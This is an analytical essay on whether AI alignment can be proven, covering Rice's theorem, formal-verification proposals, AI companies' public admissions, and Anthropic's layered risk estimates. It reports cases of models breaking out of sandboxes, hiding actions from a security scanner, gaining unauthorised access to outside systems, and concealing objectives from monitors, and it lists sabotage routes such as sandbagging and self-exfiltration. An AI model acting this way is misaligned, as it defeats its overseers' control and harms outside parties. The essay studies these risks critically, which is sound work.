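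Suppose that a program, the judge, can decide whether any output is acceptable for its input. Suppose also that a second program, the verifier, can read the code of any model and report whether the judge would accept every output the model could ever produce. A programmer could then write a model that contains a copy of the verifier and starts by running it on the model's own code. If the verifier reports that the model is aligned, the model produces an output that the judge rejects. If the verifier reports that the model is misaligned, the model produces only outputs that the judge accepts. The verifier is wrong either way, so no verifier can be right about every model.

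This is a case of Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can decide for every program whether that program will ever stop running.

Some writers draw sweeping conclusions from these results. *The Verification Gap* cites Rice's theorem and the work of Melo and colleagues as part of its evidence for "provable limitations on our ability to guarantee AI safety". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses Turing's work and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably.

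But Rice's theorem is about checking arbitrary programs, and a developer needs to check only one model, which it built itself. No program can tell for every program whether it will stop, yet it is easy to prove that a program that adds two numbers will stop. Unpredictable behavior doesn't rule out a proof either. A programmer can prove that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can predict those moves without being about as good at chess.

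Melo and colleagues themselves reach almost the opposite conclusion to that of *The Verification Gap*. They titled the published version of their paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They propose that developers start with components proven to have a given property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so that every system built this way has the property too.

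An ordinary neural network already avoids the theorem in one respect. It performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always stops, and its inputs have a limited length. In principle, a developer could try every possible input and show each result to the judge, but there are far too many to test in practice. A message of 125 characters takes up about 1,000 bits, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages, a number with 302 digits.

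Melo and colleagues suggest an easier method, in which the judge checks each output before it is released and the system replaces any rejected output with a harmless one. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Nothing in its training stops it from answering 1.3, but a final step that limits the output to between 0 and 1 guarantees a valid probability.

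Agents need one more precaution. A developer makes an agent by running a model in a loop, where each output helps determine the next step. Such a loop might never end, and the judge would then never see a finished result. Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the number of steps. They acknowledge that a machine that always stops may still be misaligned. The limit only ensures that someone could compute whether the machine is aligned.

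The harder problem is that nobody has the judge. For the cat picture, it is a line of code. For "tries to do what its developers and users legitimately intend", nobody knows how to write it, and Melo and colleagues call this the main difficulty in practice. (A judge of single outputs would also miss much of what matters about aims, since a model biding its time can produce acceptable outputs for years.)

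Other impossibility results also depend on strict definitions. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted, and generally intelligent all at once. But they define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. A system could fall short of both standards and still be a very good product.

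### Guarantees by design

If a proof is possible only for systems that developers design with proof in mind, perhaps they should build those. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes doing so with an approach that needs three components. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** defines which effects people will accept. A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

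For an AI that controls a hospital drug pump, the world model would be a set of equations for how quickly a patient's body absorbs and clears the drug. The specification would be that the amount in the blood must never exceed a certain level. The verifier would have to prove that no sequence of commands the AI can send would push the amount above that level. Engineers could make this much easier by adding a simple controller that blocks any dose the equations show to be dangerous, and then verifying the controller rather than the AI.

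This approach is attractive because it avoids the problems with testing. The proof covers every command, whether or not the AI thinks someone is watching, and it holds even if the AI's aims are terrible. Nobody has to work out what the model is thinking or find a representative sample of patients.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues from consistency. Societies already hold critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous when they fail, so they should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, the developer should have to show that its system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers could feasibly do this while keeping their systems competitive with AI that comes without guarantees. If they are right, a developer who offers only a risk estimate could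 have provided more.

Critics mostly accept the logic of such a proof but doubt its assumptions. In the hospital example, suppose that one patient's kidneys clear the drug at half the rate the equations assume. The proof is still valid, but the patient gets an overdose. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. Bridge builders allow for such mismatches by making bridges stronger than the calculations require, but software rarely has an equivalent safety margin.

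Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal proofs fall far short of guaranteeing how AI systems will behave in the wider world. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares one proposal for formal verification to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, so they can hardly write equations for everything an AI might do to the body.

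Specifying correct behaviour is no easier. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that attempts to do so face theoretical as well as practical limits. For a drug pump, "Never let the drug exceed this level" is a clear rule, but it permits the pump to deliver nothing and leave the patient in agony. Someone can add a minimum dose, then a rule for patients who are allergic, and so on. But no one can ever prove that the list is complete, because it has to match what people want, which isn't defined mathematically.

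One of Tegmark's collaborators replied in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody needs to verify general software, because developers can design their systems for verification. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on Rice's theorem, but a weaker one to Dickson, because careful software design doesn't supply the missing rules of biology. Another commenter strongly supported shipping software with proofs about it, but still found the proposals under discussion "wildly unrealistic".

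The disagreement narrows when the job is specific. A guarantee may mean a great deal for a pump, or for a controller that keeps a power station within its limits, because the world model may be good enough and the specification short enough. Nobody has a world model that good or a specification that short for a general assistant that both gives medical advice and writes software.

A guarantee of this kind would prove that the system is safe whether or not the model inside it is aligned. The AI behind the pump's controller might be trying to poison every patient, and the proof would still hold. A safe system may be all a hospital needs, but the developer still couldn't claim that the model was aligned.

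### What changes when AI writes the proofs

Formal verification was also slow until recently, because experts needed a very long time to write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The collaborator who replied to Dickson had predicted that AI would match a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026 and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

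He was right about the mathematics. How that affects safety depends on which part of the work was limiting progress. Littlewood and Strigini identified two weaknesses of proofs: people and proof-writing software make mistakes, and the formal description may not match reality. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the mistakes but thought the mismatch would remain. AI provers and automatic checkers have since done much to reduce the mistakes. They make verification easier, but the world model and the specification are about as hard to get right as before.

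Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed for centuries about what they were trying to prove. An equivalent theorem about alignment might begin "for every input, the judge approves the model's output", but it would be incomplete until somebody defined the judge.

Developers could also ask AI to write the world model and the specification, but they would then have to trust the AI in a way they don't when it writes proofs. A small, well-understood program can catch any false step in a proof, even if a misaligned model wrote it. But that program can't catch a loophole that a misaligned model leaves in the specification, because it only checks whether the system meets the specification. Humans would have to find the loophole by reading a document that may run to thousands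 of pages.

Easily produced proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. Developers could prove, for example, that the program enclosing an agent never passes on a message without permission. A person could check such a short specification, although the proof would still depend on the hardware behaving as described. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, but says that this doesn't replace work on AI safety and that a company offering only verified tools would lose out to companies offering generally capable AI.

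### Unproved and unprovable

Premise 1 holds as a claim about the present. No developer can prove that a current general-purpose model is aligned, because nobody has defined alignment precisely enough to prove it, and test results leave serious doubt when the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

Some limits on what a developer can prove will remain however good the technology becomes. No program can correctly sort all possible models into aligned and misaligned ones. After any finite number of clean tests, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is above zero. A proof also can't establish that a formal specification captures what people meant, because what they meant is informal. People can only examine the specification, argue about it and become more confident in it.

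Alignment may still be provable in some useful sense. A developer might one day build a particular system whose relevant workings are simple enough to check, and prove that it meets a specification that almost everyone who has studied it accepts. Neither Rice's theorem nor Dickson's objections rule that out. Nor does the lack of a proof so far, since Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years before someone proved it.

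A developer should therefore be careful about how it admits that it has no proof. It can truthfully say that it cannot prove its model is aligned, but the claim that nobody can ever prove a model is aligned goes beyond the evidence. That claim is also convenient for a company to believe, because it makes the proof seem mathematically impossible instead of work that the company hasn't done.

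## What have AI companies admitted about their alignment methods?

AI developers have supplied some of the evidence for premise 1, that no developer can show its model is aligned. Since 2023, people at the leading companies have said publicly that they don't know how to align much more capable systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also described misbehaviour in models they had already built.

These people know more about their models than outsiders do, so their statements are useful evidence. But a company can have reasons for admitting a weakness besides its being true. A carmaker that warns about the dangers of flying cars loses no sales and may seem responsible and technically advanced. If it says the brakes on this year's model sometimes fail, people have much better reason to believe it. Similarly, an admission about an AI model on sale today is more credible than one about a model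 nobody has built.

### The first admissions

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It planned for several possibilities, from alignment being fairly easy to it being essentially impossible. Anthropic said that in the worst case, its job would be to gather evidence of the problem and warn others.

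OpenAI was more specific that July, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It explained that its methods, such as training on human ratings, depend on people being able to supervise the model. Because people won't be able to reliably supervise such systems, it concluded, "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI was making a prediction about future systems and didn't say that its methods had failed on ChatGPT.

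OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. A year later it published *How we think about safety and alignment*, the page that sets out its case for layered safeguards and learning from releases. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* accuses the company of leaving out what it had admitted in 2023. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The reply belongs to a series whose authors speak only for themselves.)

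The reply's best example concerns a method in which an AI writes critiques that help people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. OpenAI presented the method as one that improves as models do. It published that research in June 2022, a year before it announced that its techniques wouldn't scale to superintelligence. The 2025 page also recommends remote monitoring, secure containment and fail-safes, but doesn't mention that a superintelligence might get past them. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, made that point in 2015, when he wrote that he was "not very optimistic" about similar measures except against accidental errors.

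MIRI's author also compares OpenAI's talk of uncertainty to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the tobacco companies used uncertainty to deny a danger, whereas OpenAI acknowledges a danger and uses uncertainty to argue for learning by building. The charge of omission is stronger. OpenAI did concede in 2025 that its plan to use AI to align superintelligence was "not yet proven", but that tells readers less than its 2023 warning that the existing methods would fail. By Grice's rules of conversation, a listener who remembers the specific warning and now hears only the vague one will assume that OpenAI has changed its mind, and if it has, it could have explained why.

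### Current models and future ones

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, then use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if that fails. This is a mild admission that alignment training might not work, since a careful engineer might want the second line anyway. In METR's comparison of safety policies, xAI listed loss of control and Meta did not, but listing a danger doesn't show how well a company's methods deal with it.

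OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them, and that this would take more technical work. This condition applies only to a future product, but it is still useful because outsiders can hold the company to it later.

Two senior researchers at Anthropic have distinguished more explicitly between aligning current models and aligning future ones. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), considers current models fairly well aligned. He expects the hard part to come when developers have to oversee systems smarter than they are, and when they train models to pursue goals over long periods. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, was more hopeful a few months later in *Alignment is not solved but it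 increasingly looks solvable*. He thinks developers may only need to align an AI that is good enough at alignment research to take over that research. Both call the problem unsolved, but that word alone doesn't show how differently they rate the chances of solving it.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

One of Hubinger's worries was long-running work, which caused trouble for OpenAI within the year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's "existing deployment evaluations had not captured", and OpenAI paused the access.

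Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. This one often kept trying. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only on an internal channel, but the rules of the public contest it was working on required entrants to submit their results to a public website. It followed the contest's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted there. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from accessing other systems' private solutions, and it found a way to hide its actions from the scanner and openly told the user that this was its purpose.

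OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time. A long task can consist of steps that each look acceptable but add up to something nobody would have approved, and a model with days to work can learn which steps the controls allow. So OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause it. The company also turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and made the model's work easier for users to inspect.

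OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This evidence is limited because a replay doesn't always lead the model to attempt the same thing again, as OpenAI notes, and several weeks of limited use can't rule out a rare failure.

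The admission is much more damaging to OpenAI than its predictions about superintelligence because it concerns a model that was in use and gives outsiders concrete incidents to consider. But OpenAI also draws a flattering lesson from it. The company argues that starting with limited, monitored access let it find the problems before they could spread, and that the episode therefore supports its policy of gradual release. That is a reasonable reading when the early failures are small, but the episode can't show that the first failure of a more capable model would be small too.

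### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given the fullest account of what is wrong with current methods of anyone in such a position. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026), he describes AI as "grown more than designed" and large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given. Value alignment is whether it holds to broader principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to empty her inbox. An assistant with goal alignment would try to empty it, and one that also had value alignment would stop before deleting an unread letter from a lawyer, which the manager hadn't thought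 to mention. Pachocki says the boundary can be blurry, and in this example a good enough understanding of the goal would also save the letter. When he talks about the long-term problem, he means value alignment.

In one of the two main kinds of alignment training, developers reward good behaviour while the model is learning to complete tasks. A grader, usually another AI, compares the model's actions with a written description of how it should behave, and the model earns more reward when they match. Pachocki says this can work very well in the average case. But it is brittle, because it depends on which situations came up in training and how the model applies what it learned to new ones. His example is the security incident involving Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of bounds and went against the spirit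 of their training.

The other kind draws on what the model absorbed in pre-training. That text describes many decent people, so developers try to get the model to behave like one, either by giving it carefully written examples or by steering it towards that part of the text. This approach holds up poorly under further training. If developers train a model whose thoughts seem well-meaning hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts to fit the objective. It might begin with "I should respect the owner's wishes" and end up at "the owner would surely want me to finish". Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

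OpenAI works on aligning models through rewards, through good character, and through mixtures of the two. Combining them helps only if they fail for different reasons. A very capable agent on a long and difficult task faces both the unfamiliar situations in which rewards fail and the pressure to achieve hard things under which good character fails. The two may therefore fail together, even though the causes look different.

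The 2023 argument was that people can't supervise systems much smarter than themselves. AI graders partly address this because they can check far more than people can. Pachocki's objection would remain even if every grade were correct, because nobody can grade behaviour in situations that haven't come up yet. Predicting that behaviour would take a theory of how training generalizes. "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization," he writes, and he doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he thinks being able to check whether alignment methods have worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

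OpenAI's main bet for that checking is to monitor the model's written chain of thought. During training, OpenAI rewards the model for its results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning that led to them. The model then has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning, much as people tend to be franker in a diary that they don't expect anyone to mark. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look presentable. (It also wanted to stop competitors from copying it.)

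Pachocki reports that OpenAI's tests now show its ability to rely on this method to be "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise, so less of the reasoning stays private. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They have become much smarter even without writing their reasoning down, so a monitor has less to read. He thinks these problems may be solvable, perhaps by combining the written reasoning with signals from inside the network.

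These admissions are worse together than separately because a developer without a theory has to rely on tests and monitoring. Models increasingly recognise tests, and the best monitoring tool is becoming less useful as models improve. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he warns that alignment may not improve sufficiently faster than intelligence.

Near the end he writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A headline could easily omit most of those qualifications. He doesn't call today's models unacceptably dangerous, and a company could agree with him fully and still keep scaling more slowly, or at full speed for a little while. He also treats "solved" as a matter of degree, and the degree required depends on what a company plans to do next. Although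 he uses the word "solved", he is judging whether the remaining risk would be acceptable at a given speed.

He hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until the industry has shared safety standards. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself "as needed", but doesn't say what would make that necessary. Even if these admissions are true, that doesn't settle whether a company is obliged to stop.

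### What Anthropic told investors

Seven weeks later, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, because it wanted to sell shares to the public. The main part of such a filing is the prospectus, which must tell investors what they would be buying and what could go wrong.

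Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's SEC filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In the sentence that drew most of the attention, Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) prints the sentence in full.

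Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. The company says its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Pachocki had written something similar about OpenAI's monitoring. The two companies compete fiercely and were addressing different audiences, so their agreement is better evidence than either statement alone.

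Anthropic's models also write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". Misaligned models could therefore undermine the work meant to detect their misalignment, or introduce weaknesses into the training of future models. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a flaw in one Claude model could also spread to its successors and compound "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate". This matters for Leike's hope of handing alignment research over to AI, because a subtly misaligned AI researcher may pass its mistakes on to the next one.

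*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. But by the definition used here, a model can also be misaligned in how it pursues an assigned task, and Anthropic is unlikely to have approved of breaking into a stranger's system to pass a test. The company also concedes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them.

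Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. They are comparing it with different things. The filing is startling next to other companies' prospectuses but restrained next to what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing's sentence about existential risk gives no figure, and an investor couldn't tell that the words "within our organization" include him.

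In September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, the company's alignment science lead, Hubinger, publicly put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* then tried drafting Anthropic's risk factor, beginning with a warning that there was no guarantee its products wouldn't "precipitate the collapse of civilization". The State of AI described the company's dilemma before the filing appeared. If Anthropic wrote about the risk as its staff did, it would give a damaging document to anyone who later wanted to sue. If it said much less, Hubinger would be on record contradicting it. The sentence Anthropic filed avoids both problems by reporting that people have concerns without stating whether the company shares them.

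### Why a prospectus is different evidence

Someone who reads Pachocki's essay and finds out later that it was wrong can complain, but will rarely have an obvious claim for money. An investor who buys shares under a registration statement often does. American law lets such investors sue if the document contained an important falsehood, or left out a fact that it needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and directors can be liable too. Lawyers therefore check each sentence in a way that nobody checks a blog post. (The SEC doesn't do this for them: the cover states that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The cover also describes the document as preliminary, and Anthropic filed an amended version on 2 November.)

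But the law mainly punishes companies for leaving risks out, and they face little penalty for including too many. If a Claude model causes a disaster and Anthropic's share price collapses, these warnings will make it harder for investors to claim that the company hid the danger. Lawyers who aren't sure whether to mention a risk will therefore usually mention it, which is one reason these sections grow so long. By Mills's count, Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600. Length alone is a poor measure of danger, though, since the section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400.

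The warnings also concern danger to investors' money. In the passages Ortutay quotes, Anthropic says that its models may develop too fast for its safety measures, and that this "could adversely affect our business". A prospectus has to describe risks to the business, so this wording doesn't show that the company cares only about its business. For the same reason, the public can learn little from a prospectus about how likely a catastrophe is, since "could" is compatible with both one chance in ten and one in a billion.

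Anthropic's statements about what its models have done are among the most reliable of all these admissions. A statement that people have already got past the safeguards, or that four models have already broken into outside systems, is a factual claim that investors could show to be false. American courts have also allowed investors to sue companies that described something as a mere possibility after it had happened, so a company has a legal reason to report past failures as things that have happened. Anthropic's statements about what its models might do are among the least informative, because any lawyer would include a warning such as "safeguards may fail".

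### Who gains from an admission

Warnings about AI can serve a commercial purpose as well as a legal one. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety. A warning that AI might threaten humanity also implies that the product is very powerful. The warning doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion and that its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, 19 November.

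OpenAI has something to gain too. Pachocki wants governments or other bodies to impose safety standards on the whole industry, and a rule that binds everyone would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than holding back alone. When he writes that "no lab" has solved the problem, he includes OpenAI but avoids comparing it with other labs. His clearest example of well-meaning reasoning that gave way under pressure comes from another company's model.

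The admissions could still be true, but readers have reason to ask whether the speakers would have made them even if they were false. A company might warn about superintelligence either way, because the warning has little downside and makes a good impression. It is much harder to see why OpenAI would invent a failure of its own tests, or why Pachocki would exaggerate the decline of the monitoring method his company was relying on most. Those statements also fit what outside testers have found about evaluation awareness.

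The strongest admissions are about current methods, so they support premise 1 without speculation about superintelligence. The companies have admitted that they can't be sure their models are aligned, and that being sure may get harder. These admissions don't show that today's models are mostly misaligned. Hubinger thinks they are mostly aligned, and Pachocki reports improvement.

MIRI's author wanted OpenAI to acknowledge the threat of extinction consistently in public and to explain plainly why alignment is difficult. Pachocki's essay largely meets the second request. It doesn't meet the first, because he writes about people losing control of the future but never mentions extinction.

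Customers are less likely to see these admissions than people who read safety essays. OpenAI announced its long-running model's success in geometry about two months before it published an account of the model's misbehaviour. Its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra featured the model's clean result on staying within permitted targets. OpenAI added its caution about such results later, in a revision to the long system card, which most customers have no reason to open.

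## How is a layered and revisable risk claim put together?

A developer that can't be sure its models are aligned still has to decide whether to use them, and to explain why. Anthropic has published the fullest explanations so far, in a series of risk reports that began in October 2025. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long.

### From "very low" to "low"

The series began as a rehearsal for reports that Anthropic's policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered the models the company had in use in the summer of 2025. It assessed the risk that a misaligned model, acting by itself, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Two reviews came out with the report, one from inside Anthropic and one from METR. Anthropic cut some passages from the public version,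 either for commercial reasons or because they might help people misuse AI, but let both sets of reviewers read them and comment on the cuts. Most of the evidence dated from before 20 August, so it was about ten weeks old when the report came out.

The rating was still "very low" in February 2026, when Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the February edition of its broader *Risk Report* (2026). Both relied first on past experience. Anthropic's earlier models hadn't turned out to have dangerous aims, and researchers who tried to build subtly misaligned models on purpose had found it difficult. Anthropic then tested the new model and found no dangerous aims. It also argued that the model wasn't reliable enough at complicated tasks to have fooled the tests, an argument that weakens as models become more reliable.

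Anthropic changed the wording of its risk claim in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though Anthropic considered the model better aligned than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explained the higher risk by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A skilled and careful guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the skilled one for harder climbs. A more capable model likewise gets harder work and more freedom to do it.

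Anthropic corrected the April update three days after publishing it. The first version implied that testers had tried to defeat the company's whole monitoring system, when they had attacked only one key component. The correction made the safeguards look slightly less well tested, and Anthropic recorded it in a list of changes at the front of the update.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally called the alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, but seven weeks later the official rating became "low".

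Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the August change and Anthropic's reason for it, a run of recent cybersecurity incidents. Three involved Anthropic's own models, and the company had disclosed them two weeks earlier in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to "our increased uncertainty" after such disclosures.

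Anthropic changed the rating twice, in April because it thought its new model could do more damage, and in August because it had become less sure of its own reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" anyway. A company may therefore be right to raise a risk rating even when it hasn't measured any rise in the risk.

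### Eight routes to a catastrophe

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers three dangers: misalignment, AI that speeds up research too fast for society to cope, and AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat stronger model that the company uses heavily for its own work and does not plan to release.

Anthropic imagines a model with a lot of access inside some organisation, which uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. The catastrophe may come much later. If a model quietly spoils an experiment that would have detected misalignment, the harm might come from its successor's successor. The company lists eight ways this could happen:

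1. The model holds back effort on safety research in general, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It leaves hidden weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use.
4. It corrupts the data that will train future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company's computers and runs independently.
6. It keeps a copy of itself running inside the company without supervision.
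7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

METR (2026) listed similar pathways in its review of the February report on Opus 4.6, so they are not new. The August report explains more fully how they combine.

Anthropic's list of eight threats may be incomplete, and it leaves out models that somebody has made misaligned on purpose, for example by planting harmful training data. Anthropic addresses the first problem with Claim 7, that its list is sufficient, and the second with Claim 8, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

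Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. Anthropic knew about the eight pathways when it chose its defences, so having an answer to each is weak evidence that it can handle a danger it hasn't thought of. He would give the result more weight if Anthropic had built its defences without using the eight pathways and then tested the defences against them. He also thinks the list focuses too much on deliberate wrongdoing. In the OpenAI episode that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, much of the damage was a by-product of models pursuing a task.

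Claim 8 creates an arithmetic problem, because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz points out that if the risk from engineered misalignment is "low" by itself, the overall risk can't be "very low".

### Splitting the risk into parts

Anthropic starts with an unusually fine-grained definition of accidental misalignment, which applies to a single computation, meaning one piece of a model's processing. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. It doesn't have to leave a visible trace. The same model can therefore be aligned in one task and misaligned in the next, and the company can in principle add up the expected harm from everything its models do.

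Anthropic then sorts misalignment in two ways. Misalignment is known if the company has reason to think it exists, and unknown otherwise. It is pervasive if it occurs across such a wide range of situations that it should have shown up in training or testing, and context-dependent if it occurs only in circumstances so narrow that the company could have missed it. For example, an assistant that exaggerates its success on every kind of task is pervasively misaligned, while the misalignment is context-dependent if the assistant misbehaves only when it sees a rival company's source code.

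Mowshowitz observes that the "context" could also be any situation the model confidently classifies as not a test. Such a model might misbehave through most of its real work and still count as context-dependent because the tests would never show it, so the label makes the problem sound narrower than it might be.

The risk through the eight pathways is then a sum of three terms:

risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

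and each term is a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated

As Mowshowitz says, both steps are accounting identities, so they are true by definition. A shop's takings equal its number of customers times their average spend, whether or not the shop is doing well. Someone who thinks Mythos 5 will probably end civilisation could accept both of Anthropic's equations and put different numbers in.

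Anthropic gives its estimates for each kind of misalignment in words. Known misalignment certainly occurs, because the company has seen it, but Anthropic judges the expected harm low and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but is much less confident about coping with it, and says catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It judges the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment low, with less confidence than in its claim about the pervasive kind, and again expects the safeguards to work.

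The table expresses these words as numbers, which are **invented** and are not Anthropic's. Harm is on a scale where 1 is a full catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share unmitigated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
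| Total | | | | 0.0013 |

Writing the risk out like this makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who get different totals can compare rows to find the number they dispute. It also clears up the puzzle about Mythos Preview. If a new model is half as likely to misbehave as the old one but can do three times as much harm when it does, the expected harm goes up by half.

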